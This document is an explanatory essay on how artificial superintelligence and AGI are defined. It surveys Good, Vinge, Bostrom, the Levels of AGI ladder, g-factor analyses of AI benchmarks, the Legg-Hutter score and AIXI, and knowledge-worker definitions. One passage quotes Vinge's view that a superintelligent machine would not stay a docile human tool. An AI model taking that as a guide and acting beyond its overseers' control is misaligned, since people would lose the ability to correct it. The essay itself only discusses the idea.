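# Defining artificial superintelligence by comparison with human ability and human needs

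## What superintelligence has meant since 1965

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is artificial intelligence that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive work, such as analysis, writing, planning and design. It is defined by how a machine's ability compares with people's, not by how the machine works. Authors have disagreed for sixty years about which people it must outperform, at which tasks, and by how much.

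Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*), but he did not define the idea further. The definitions that followed, from 1965 on, all fit one schema, in which a system S outperforms humans H at tasks T by a margin M. H is the comparison class, the people the system is measured against. T is the task range, the things it must do better, and M is how much better it must do them. Most authors specify some of these variables carefully and leave the others to the reader.

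### Good, Vinge and Bostrom

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, published in 1965 by the British statistician I. J. Good, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. *The Singularity*, Chalmers's philosophical analysis of what might follow from such a machine, takes its basic argument from the same passage.

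Good's argument relies on only one of the intellectual activities in his definition, the design of machines. A machine that far surpassed every engineer at designing machines could start the same process even if it were hopeless at law and poetry, so "all" is a stronger condition than the conclusion needs. The phrase "any man however clever" is a weaker condition than it may seem, because it refers to individuals. The machine has to beat the best chemist at chemistry and the best novelist at writing novels, but it does not have to beat a laboratory of three hundred chemists.

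The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge used a broader and looser definition. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote of "entities with greater than human intelligence" without specifying H or T. He named four ways they might arise: computers might become superhumanly intelligent; large networks and their users might do so together; people might become so closely joined to computers that the pair counted as superhuman; or biologists might improve the human brain. Only the first is plainly artificial. Vinge is better known for claiming that forecasting fails once such entities exist.

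Vinge did add a distinction within M. "Weak superhumanity" is a mind like ours running faster, while "strong superhumanity" is a mind of a better kind. He doubted that a dog's mind running at enormous speed would produce any human insight, even after a thousand years of doggy life. The example exposes a gap in the schema, because whether a fast but otherwise ordinary mind outperforms us depends on whether time is limited. If it and a human each had an hour to write a legal brief, it would easily write the better one, but with unlimited time for both it might only match the human.

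Most later definitions derive from one by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Bostrom named social skills and wisdom among these fields, along with creativity in science. "Practically every" allows exceptions that Good's "all" does not. The inclusion of social skills rules out a system that calculates brilliantly but has no understanding of people.

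Bostrom also considered whether companies and the scientific community are already superintelligences, since they can do things that no individual can. He concluded that they are not, because they are not intellects and because in many fields they do much worse than one brain. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". That objection would not apply to ten thousand copies of an AI program that worked together and answered through a single voice, since they could hold such a conversation. It is harder to say whether they would make up one intellect, though Bostrom did allow that a superintelligence might be an ensemble of networked computers.

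In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom "tentatively" counted an intellect as a superintelligence if it "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest", as quoted in the expert survey *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The comparison is now with "humans" rather than the best human brains. Read literally, this is a weaker requirement, since a system could greatly exceed most humans and still perform worse than the best, though few readers seem to have taken it that way. The new phrase "of interest" also leaves open whose interest counts. The book divides superintelligence into three forms, based on speed, number of minds and quality.

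### The wording now in use

Current definitions, like Bostrom's, compare AI with human ability. The plainest comes from Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), most of whom work at the AI company Google DeepMind. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* defines an ASI as a system that outperforms 100% of humans over a wide range of tasks, by any margin.

A later report from the same company sets a much higher bar. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) start from "superhuman abilities across virtually all tasks and domains of human interest and activity", and then require the system to beat large groups of experts, however well organised. For example, an ASI would reliably do better than tens of thousands of experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and would take perhaps a tenth of the time. They chose such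 a high bar partly to avoid having to say where an individual ends and a collective begins, because a single ASI may consist of millions of copies running at once.

Both of these leave M in words. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) gives it a formula. At the top of this scale an agent must surpass teams of experts in every family of tasks in a fixed set of tests. For each family the tester computes

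m = (q_A − q_H) / (s / √n)

where q_A and q_H are the average scores of the agent and the expert team, n is the number of tasks in the family, and s is the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences between them. The agent passes if m reaches a chosen threshold, for example 2, which corresponds roughly to 95% confidence. This is exact, but what it measures is how sure the tester can be that there is a lead. The size of the lead hardly matters. With four times as many tasks, half the lead is enough, and with a long enough test a trivial advantage passes. When Good and Bostrom wrote "far" and "much", they surely meant something else.

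| Definition | System S | Humans H | Tasks T | Margin M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | A machine | Any individual, however clever | All intellectual activities | "Far" |
| Vinge, 1993 | Computers, networks, joined or enhanced humans | Not specified | Not specified | Any; faster (weak) or better in kind (strong) |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Any intellect | The best human brains | Practically every field | "Much smarter" |
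| Bostrom, 2014 | Any intellect | "Humans" | Virtually all domains of interest | "Greatly" |
| Morris and colleagues, 2023 | An AI system | Every human | A wide range of non-physical tasks | Any lead |
| *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale*, 2025 | An autonomous agent | Teams of experts | Every family in a set of tests | A statistically significant lead |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | An AI system, possibly many copies | Large, well-coordinated groups of experts | Virtually all tasks of human interest | Reliably better, and about ten times faster |

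The definitions differ on which humans to compare against (H), which tasks to include (T) and how large the margin must be (M), so whether a system counts as an ASI can depend on the definition used. A system that was only slightly better than every individual at every kind of cognitive work would be an ASI under Morris and colleagues' definition, but not under Good's or Bostrom's. A system that was far better than any individual, but worse than the combined research staff of a large drug company, would meet Good's definition and Bostrom's 1998 definition but not that of Genewein and colleagues. The definitions also can't be ranked from lenient to strict, because one can be stricter about H and another about T. A system that far outperformed every research institute on Earth but couldn't write a good joke would have a fair claim under "virtually all tasks" but not under Good's "all".

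### AGI, narrow systems and uneven profiles

Authors usually contrast ASI with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks. Such a program could, for example, keep a firm's accounts, draft its letters and then learn to plan its deliveries, each about as well as an ordinary person. Genewein and colleagues use "AGI" this way, for a system at the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Others define AGI more strictly. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), an essay arguing against building such systems, calls general AI at the average human level only "weak" AGI and reserves "full" AGI for a system that can perform, on its own, roughly all human intellectual tasks at or beyond expert level.

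That second system is already close to ASI. Genewein and colleagues remark that a machine that only matched human experts across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too. No person is an expert in everything, so a machine that equalled the best surgeon in surgical judgement and the best tax lawyer in tax law would have a range that no human has, even if it surpassed no expert in their own field.

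A narrow superhuman system is better than every human in only one field. The chess program Stockfish is a familiar example. According to Morris and colleagues, AlphaFold performs a single task, predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, better than the world's top scientists. Neither system is a superintelligence on any definition that specifies T, because each has a T with only one member.

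Existing general-purpose systems are far above humans at some tasks and below them at others, a profile the literature often calls "jagged". In September 2023 Morris and colleagues judged that the leading language models (programs such as ChatGPT that produce text) matched the typical skilled adult at short essays and simple coding, but were much weaker at mathematics and at getting facts right. By 2026 mathematics had become a strength. Genewein and colleagues cited AI runs that had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, but still considered current models not general enough for AGI.

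If a system qualifies as AGI only when its weaker abilities reach the human median, its stronger ones will by then be well above it, so the system will not resemble a colleague of ordinary talents. Genewein and colleagues accept this, writing that the first AGI will already be superhuman on many tasks. It will then differ from ASI largely in its weakest abilities.

### The "Levels of AGI" ladder

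Morris and colleagues tried to place all these systems on one chart with two dimensions, performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does at a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks over which it reaches that standard. The chart has six levels of performance and two categories of generality, narrow and general, with examples from 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
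|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, a rule-based program of 1971 | ChatGPT, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
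| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this cell is ASI |

In the 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues renamed Level 4 "Exceptional". A general system's rating is the highest level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, though it may reach a higher level on some. Older definitions of AGI fit at widely different levels. OpenAI's 2018 threshold, the replacement of human labour, fits best at Level 4. Several well-known academic definitions fit at Level 2, and the definition used by two authors who held that AGI had already arrived fits at Level 1.

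The percentiles refer to adults who have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's English writing only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This restriction raises the thresholds considerably. Most adults cannot read a chest X-ray, so a system's reading would be compared with the median radiologist's. A Competent AGI would have to match the median radiologist, the median patent lawyer and the median translator of Finnish, or at least most such specialists, which no living person can do. Genewein and colleagues equate their "median human-level" AGI with Competent AGI, but the two standards differ on any skill that most adults lack.

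Percentiles also can't distinguish between systems that outperform everyone. A percentile records how many people a system beats, but not by how much, so a machine slightly better than the best human at most things shares Level 5 with one that is vastly better. Even placing a system on the upper levels is uncertain. Morris and colleagues put AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, at Level 4, while Genewein and colleagues list it among systems that are superhuman in a single domain.

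No one can run the test yet. Morris and colleagues propose no benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), and they say they have not settled which tasks should count or what share of them a system must pass. They expect the share to be very high but probably short of 100%, since people too are generally intelligent without being good at everything. They also leave open whether the humans in the comparison may use tools. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions, rates the ladder lower because of these gaps. It accepts that the test exists in principle, but finds that the link between percentiles and levels needs further specification and that no fixed procedure governs how the levels or benchmarks would be revised.

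Another objection, reported in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria, is that the ladder's two columns treat generality as all or nothing. A system that could do any office task and nothing else would have to go in one column, though neither describes it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use several levels of generality instead. This seems a clear improvement, though it requires someone to draw more boundaries. The ladder remains useful for a more modest purpose. It requires anyone who announces "human-level" AI to say which humans and how many tasks they mean, and it makes the claim fairly easy to refute, since a critic need only find things that people can typically do and the system cannot.

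### What the definitions leave open

Bostrom stated explicitly that a superintelligence need not be conscious. His 1998 definition describes what an intellect can do and leaves open whether it experiences anything. Morris and colleagues take the same approach under the heading "capabilities, not processes". Vinge did write of computers that are "awake", but he put the word in quotation marks and never made it a condition. Leaving consciousness out is practical because we can score a machine's translations but have no agreed way to measure its consciousness.

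The definitions also put few limits on hardware. Bostrom's 1998 paper allows a digital computer or cultured brain tissue, and his *FAQ*, posted to a mailing list in August of that year, adds a human brain with extra circuitry. "Artificial" in ASI narrows this to things that people build, and nearly everyone now uses the term to mean software running on digital computers. Genewein and colleagues think the difference matters for what such a system could become, since people can copy software exactly, including its memories, but cannot copy a brain. To meet their standard of performance, though, cultured brain tissue would have to outperform the same experts as software would.

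Writers disagree more about whether a superintelligence has goals of its own. Good wrote that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to control it. This condition is not part of his definition, so a machine can be ultraintelligent without being docile. Vinge thought it false to hope for docility, because such a machine would no more be a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. One could reject this prediction without changing the meaning of "superintelligence". Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale from ability, and they point out that people might build an AGI and decide not to let it act alone.

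The separation is not quite complete. If T includes running a company or a ten-year research programme, then a system that wins at T must be able to hold an aim for years, work out the steps towards it and recover when one fails. A wide enough range of tasks therefore requires purposeful behaviour, though the aim may still come from the system's owners.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale* adds further requirements to the definition of superintelligence. Besides outperforming experts, a system at the top of the scale must show accelerating self-improvement and score near the maximum for coordination and for embodiment, its ability to act in the physical world. Good argued that self-improvement would follow from ultraintelligence, but this scale requires it from the start. A machine that answered every question better than any team of experts but never improved itself could be ultraintelligent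 by Good's definition and still not be superintelligent by this one.

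## What general cognitive ability is, and whether it extends above the human range

Bostrom's description of a superintelligence as "much smarter" than people assumes that intelligence comes in degrees and that the degrees continue past the smartest human. This is true of height, since a person three metres tall would simply be taller than anyone alive, but it may not be true of intelligence. Psychologists have good evidence for a general ability that varies between people, but they measure it only by comparing people with one another. To include machines, researchers have either repeated these measurements on AI models or tried to define a scale that does not refer to people.

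### The g factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. He proposed that a single hidden variable explains the correlations, and called it g, for general intelligence. To estimate g, a researcher gives many people many tests and finds the weighted average of the scores that captures the most variation between people. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that this average typically captures 40–60% of the variation. Estimates of g from separately designed sets of tests correlate above 0.95, so the choice of tests hardly matters. The estimates also predict how well people do at school and work.

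Psychologists still disagree about why the correlations exist. Spearman thought of g as a kind of mental energy. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. A more recent theory holds that abilities improve one another. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, which makes reasoning easier. On the last two accounts, g summarises a person's abilities but does not cause them. A superintelligent machine might simply have more g if g is a cause, but if g is only a summary, saying that a machine has more of it means that it scores better on many tests, without explaining how.

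g gives a reasonable ranking of people, but the ranking does not automatically extend to anything else, because it rests on correlations between abilities in a particular population. A person who can multiply large numbers quickly is likely to have a good vocabulary as well, whereas a pocket calculator multiplies better than anyone and has no vocabulary. Researchers have also found evidence of a g factor in mice, but that does not place even the most capable mouse on the human scale.

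IQ, the best-known measure of general ability, is defined relative to other people's scores, as Legg and Hutter point out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Test designers convert raw scores so that the population has a mean of 100 and, in the United States, a standard deviation of 15. About one person in 76 billion would therefore have an IQ of 200, and only about eight billion people are alive. Saying that a machine has an IQ of 1,000 tells us how rare its score would be among people, but almost nothing about what the machine can do. Legg and Hutter add that a program made up of separate routines for number series, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ and be almost useless at anything else.

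### A common factor in AI benchmark scores

Several researchers have run the same kind of analysis with AI models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) examined 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors rather than one. They interpreted these as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word of a text).

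Later studies have mostly found one dominant factor. Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models and estimated that a general factor accounts for 65.6% of the variance. One factor alone fitted the data poorly, so they added a second, weaker and narrower factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance. Krakauer's figure is 90%, but only 19 of his models had complete scores.

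Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, analysed scores on 12 benchmarks from a public leaderboard as it stood on July 6, 2026. Four of the benchmarks imitate paid professional work or tasks with many steps and tools. Across the 96 model configurations with a score on all 12 (one model can appear several times with different settings), every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, at 0.79 on average. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance the benchmarks share. Zhu fixed the hypotheses and thresholds before analysing the data, which makes the result harder to dismiss.

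| Study | Test-takers | Tests | Share of variance for the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical studies of people | People | Mental tests | 40–60% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 AI models | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 AI models | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 AI models | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 model configurations | 12 | 74.5% (of common variance) |

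The first factor's share of the variation in scores is higher for AI models than for people, but this doesn't show that AI models have a more unified intelligence. If a school gave the same tests of arithmetic, spelling and drawing to all its pupils, from age five to eighteen, the scores would correlate very strongly, mainly because older pupils are better at everything. AI models vary in size and release date much as those pupils vary in age. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor appears to be a proxy for size. When he removed the part of each score that a model's size predicts, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the first factor. Adjusting for date lowered that factor's share from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with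 so few models the true drop could be zero. Krakauer made a similar adjustment, which lowered his figure from 90% to 77%.

The correlations seem to weaken after such adjustments but not disappear. Even among models of the same age, one that is good at mathematics is likely to be good at writing code. To test how much a single number can predict, Zhu also left out each of the four work-like benchmarks in turn and estimated every model's score on it from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation and three separate factors explained 81%, so a single score evidently misses something, but not very much. The number of factors a study reports also depends on the statistical rule used to count them, and Zhu mentions one analysis that found eight.

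None of these analyses includes people among the test-takers, so researchers can use them to rank AI models against one another, much as they use g to rank people, but not to place both on one scale. Ilić and Gignac also doubt that their factor is intelligence. They prefer to call it achievement because it resembles acquired knowledge more than the ability to solve unfamiliar problems.

### The Legg-Hutter score

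Legg and Hutter wanted a measure of intelligence that could apply to a person, a dog, a fly or a robot. They collected experts' informal definitions of human intelligence and condensed them into one, which defines intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then expressed this definition mathematically.

In their framework an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent replies with an action. One of their examples is a game in which the environment tosses two coins, the agent guesses how many will land heads, and a correct guess wins both coins. Almost any game, exam or job fits the same form. The agent's score is

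Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

where:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the probability of each possible next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
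- V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, a number between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on some chosen "reference machine".
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.

Some weighting is unavoidable, since nobody can take an equal average over infinitely many environments. Legg and Hutter chose weights that favour simple environments because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial that fits the same four numbers gives 58 as the next, but a test marker would count that answer as wrong.

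The weights have a strong effect. Suppose two agents, a generalist and a specialist, are tested in three environments with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. The generalist does fairly well in the two simpler environments and badly in the complex one. The specialist performs perfectly in the complex environment and badly in the others.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's reward | Adds to score | Specialist's reward | Adds to score |
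|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 1/8 | 0.8 | 0.10000 | 0.1 | 0.01250 |
| 5 bits | 1/32 | 0.6 | 0.01875 | 0.2 | 0.00625 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0.1 | 0.00010 | 1.0 | 0.00098 |
| Total | | | 0.11885 | | 0.01973 |

The generalist scores about six times as much. Perfect performance in the 10-bit environment adds less than 0.001 to the specialist's total, and the specialist would gain as much by raising its reward in the 3-bit environment from 0.1 to 0.108. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played chess superbly but scores very low because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many. They show that even a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward would score higher.

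This is a sensible way to tell general ability from narrow skill, but the weights also make the complex tasks that interest people count for very little. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, while an agent's score depends almost entirely on those of 100 bits or less. Running a hospital surely takes more than 100 bits to describe, so running hospitals far better than any person could would add almost nothing to a machine's score.

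No one knows what a human would score, either. Legg and Hutter expect people to do well in extremely simple environments but find it hard to say how they would do in more complex ones, because much of the brain is specialised for information from human senses. They also wonder whether some machine-learning algorithms would outscore people. No one can settle this by calculation, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity K of every environment.

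### From AGI to AIXI on one continuum

An imaginary agent called AIXI would get the highest possible score. AIXI starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, and it assigns higher probabilities to simpler ones. After each observation it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then considers all the futures that might follow from each action and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer could run AIXI, because it depends on K, which no program can compute.

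Genewein and colleagues, who include Legg and Hutter, use the score to put AGI, ASI and AIXI on one continuum. An AGI lies roughly where a median person would, an ASI lies well above it, and AIXI is the endpoint, which ever more capable ASIs could approach but never reach. They give no numerical thresholds, arguing that a continuum makes precise ones unnecessary as long as AGI and ASI differ significantly. They also say that their use of the score is "not literal", and they still define AGI and ASI by comparison with human performance.

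They also caution that, on this continuum, AIXI should be compared with the method for training a language model, not with a finished model that has already read much of the internet, because AIXI is a method of learning that starts with no experience. A specialised method might beat AIXI on a particular benchmark. AIXI's advantage becomes certain only as the range of tasks widens towards everything computable.

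*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can reach AIXI's score, but that programs can come as close to it as one likes. For any program, then, some other program scores higher. If a program could in principle reproduce human behaviour, some program must score higher than a human. The proof uses a hypothetical table listing what AIXI would do in every situation it could meet during a long initial period. No one could write such a table, so the result shows only that scores above ours are possible, not how much higher they could be or how to build a program that achieves them.

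The same paper shows, more damagingly, that the choice of reference machine can reverse the ranking. Complexity depends on the machine because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, which theorists often treat as harmless, but the score uses K as an exponent, so a difference of 7 bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. Suppose that on another machine the specialist's favourite environment takes 3 bits to describe and the simplest one takes 10. The generalist's total then falls to 0.032 and the specialist's rises to 0.131.

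Leike and Hutter prove that such reversals have almost no limit. On one machine, AIXI scores close to the minimum, because nearly all the weight goes to an environment where AIXI's first move earns zero reward forever and any other first move earns the maximum. On another machine, an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, but no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine that would rule these out. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

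The continuum shows that one can coherently describe intelligence in degrees, including degrees above the human level, without mentioning people. But we can't use it to rank one real system above another until someone chooses the weights, and it offers no neutral way to choose them.

### Objections to a single scale

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that "intelligence", as forecasters of superintelligence use the word, refers to anything in particular. His 2011 essay "The Betterness Explosion" argues that they use it to mean being better in general. Intelligence in this sense would be like a decathlon score, which ranks athletes quite fairly but can be raised only by doing better in individual events, such as by jumping further or running faster. If so, saying that a machine will outperform us at everything because it is more intelligent doesn't explain why it will.

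Hanson's objection affects predictions most. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's description of the scenario he disputes, in which a small team makes one big innovation in the design of its AI system and then advances quickly. One innovation could have that effect only if it improved many abilities at once. If abilities have little in common, progress will require many separate innovations, and a small team is unlikely to make them all.

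On his website, The Technium, the technology writer Kevin Kelly makes the bolder claim that "smarter than humans" is "a meaningless concept" because intelligence has many dimensions. In *The AI Cargo Cult*, Kelly (2017) criticises Bostrom for drawing intelligence as a line with small animals near one end and geniuses near the other.

One mind can be smarter than another even if intelligence has many dimensions. Suppose we rate two minds out of ten for memory, reasoning and social skill. If one gets 9, 9 and 9 and the other gets 5, 6 and 4, the first is smarter however we weigh the three. The weights matter only when each mind is better at something, as with 9, 9 and 3 against 5, 6 and 4. Present AI systems do have mixed results like these. But most definitions of ASI require a system to be better than humans at virtually everything, so they don't need a common scale for combining abilities.

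Comparisons of ability between machines and people need a limited list of tasks. Leike and Hutter prove that, across all computable environments, no agent is better than another in some and at least as good in all the rest. Wherever two agents act differently, one can invent an environment that rewards the first for its action and punishes the second. Even the most capable machine would lose to a given person in an environment that rewarded only that person's exact choices. Nobody would put such an environment on a list of cognitive work, but leaving it out requires a decision about which tasks count, which can't be derived from the mathematics.

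François Chollet, an AI researcher quoted at length in Yampolskiy's *Human ≠ AGI* (2020), holds that generality is always relative to a range of tasks. He begins with the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that any two problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem counted equally. The theorem shows that a method can be generally good only with respect to some selection of problems. It doesn't refute Legg and Hutter, who give simple problems more weight, and Chollet himself notes that the problems of our universe are far from an equal mixture.

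Chollet argues that people selected the tasks from which g is derived. Designers of intelligence tests include only tasks that people can do, since a question that nobody could answer would be pointless. g is therefore a factor common to human tasks, and people can be very bad at others. Chollet's examples include multiplying ten-digit numbers and reasoning about shapes in four or more dimensions. People are fairly good at finding a short route through a set of points on a map, but when researchers asked for the longest route instead, they did worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest point.

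Chollet sees no reason to treat human learning efficiency as an upper limit, and he allows that we might build systems with a broader scope than ours. "Above human" can then mean needing less experience than people do to learn the same tasks, or handling tasks that people can't handle at all, and a machine could do either without the other.

Yampolskiy draws a more radical conclusion from the same material. He writes that if we measure intelligence by average performance over all possible problems, AI in 2020 may already have been smarter than any individual human, since one system could combine the best existing programs for translation, games and many other tasks. He calls this result "somewhat controversial". It seems better to take it as a sign of a flaw in the measure, which would have ranked a collection of programs that could not plan a week's work above a person only because it includes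 so many tasks that people have no use for.

### Chalmers's reply

The philosopher David Chalmers answered objections of this kind in *The Singularity* (2010). His argument for an intelligence explosion requires a cognitive capacity, G, such that systems with more G are better able to create systems with still more of it. G must also correlate with other capacities we care about, but intelligence need not be a single thing. G might be skill at designing AI systems, the one activity on which Good's argument relied. If systems that improve at this also improve at medicine, law and engineering, the argument can be made without the word "intelligence".

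This is a good answer to Kelly, because abilities can have many dimensions and still rise together. Kearns considers it a defect that the dominant factor in the benchmark studies tracks model size, because he wants to measure abilities rather than size. For Chalmers's purposes, this is closer to an advantage, because developers can increase size, and scores on many different tests tend to rise when they do.

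Hanson's objection is harder to answer in this way. Krakauer notes that AI companies deliberately train their models to do well on known benchmarks. Scores might rise together because companies train every skill at once, not because the skills have a common source. The studies so far can't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would be to improve a model at one kind of work, such as writing software, and measure how much it improves at unrelated work that its developers had ignored.

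The correlations would also have to hold above the human range, where there is little evidence either way. Krakauer found that the first factor's share of the variance on four benchmarks fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to sell models specialised for reasoning. This might be an early sign that abilities become less correlated as systems improve. But the later group contained only four models, and Krakauer regards the result as provisional.

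If cognitive abilities did not increase together, Chalmers's argument would be weakened, but the definitions of ASI would be unaffected. A company could train a separate program for each kind of cognitive work, add another to send each request to the right one, and sell them as a single system. If that system outperformed people at nearly everything, it would meet most definitions of ASI, even if its programs shared no general ability.

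## AGI as the ability of an average knowledge worker

Many definitions of AGI compare a machine with an ordinary person at work instead of defining general ability. These definitions matter for superintelligence because most authors place ASI above AGI, so a lower bar for AGI widens the gap between the two. Authors who agree on "average" as the standard differ over whose average they mean and whether the machine must do a person's tasks or hold that person's job.

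### The median co-worker and the average salary

Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has described AGI as "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a co-worker". In *Why We'll Have AGI by 2025-2028*, the technology writer Daniel Miessler (2023) called this a decent attempt that needs tightening. Altman evidently had office work in mind but did not say so. Miessler also disliked the word "median", and instead defined AGI as an AI system that can replace "a knowledge worker making the average salary in the United States". He put that salary at $87,342, from a Payscale study of 302 knowledge-worker salary profiles.

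Using the average instead of the median probably sets a slightly higher standard. If five office workers earn $50,000, $55,000, $60,000, $75,000 and $190,000, the median is $60,000 but the average is $86,000, and four of the five earn less than that. Pay is only a rough guide to ability. A bookkeeper may earn far more in Manhattan than in rural Ohio without being any better at bookkeeping. A salary is still useful because most readers can picture the person who earns it, whereas Altman's "median human", taken literally, has no training in accountancy, law or programming and would be a poor hire for most office jobs.

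Miessler did not think AGI had to be a single model. He imagined a customer-service department run by tiers of AI agents (programs that carry out work in many steps), none of which would be an AGI alone. A firm could buy a separate system for its accounts, and he would call both systems AGI. This is the weakest part of his definition, since a system that can only handle complaints does not seem general. He has since argued that even the most basic office job involves dozens or hundreds of small unplanned tasks, so a narrow system could not do it. That argument is convincing for an office coordinator, but less so for a call-centre worker who reads from a script.

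In *RAID (Real World AI Definitions)* (2024), a glossary that he keeps revising, Miessler also set a date for the comparison, defining the worker as someone who earned $80,000 in 2022. The date matters because office workers now use AI. If AI were compared with current workers, every improvement in AI would also raise the standard that AI had to meet. Genewein and colleagues recognise the same problem, but they define AGI by the median performance of "today's humans", which leaves it unclear whether those humans may use today's AI.

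Their own definition, median human level on most cognitive tasks, does not refer to a job or salary. It is also more lenient than it sounds. Read literally, it would include a system that matched the median person on 60% of cognitive tasks and was useless at the other 40%, though no employer would think of that system as a colleague.

### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) also defines AGI without reference to jobs, as an AI that at least equals "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To score AI systems against this standard, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human abilities that psychologists based on more than a century of factor analysis, the statistical method that also produced *g*. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning, and those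 into narrower ones, such as deduction.

The score covers ten broad abilities, each worth up to 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% means AGI. Testers give the system tasks like those psychologists give to people. For example, the system might have to say whether "tref" and "gref" rhyme, give the shape of a molecule, or recall the gist of a story some time after hearing it.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
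|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The project's website, *A Definition of AGI*, lists no newer models, so the scores don't cover the systems now in use. The most striking result is the zero for memory storage, which means that neither model could learn anything lasting from its own experience. Developers work around this by giving a model a very long text to read at the start of each task, such as a program's entire code, but Hendrycks and colleagues argue that this fails when a task needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

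They also warn that the total can mislead. A system with full marks in nine abilities and zero in memory storage would score 90% but have a kind of amnesia. They compare a mind to an engine, which is only as good as its weakest part, yet adding up marks lets strong parts make up for weak ones. Using the lowest of the ten marks as the score would fit the comparison better, but it would penalize a single weakness too heavily. A deaf accountant would do very badly on auditory processing, and it would be absurd for a test of human-level intelligence to give her almost no marks overall.

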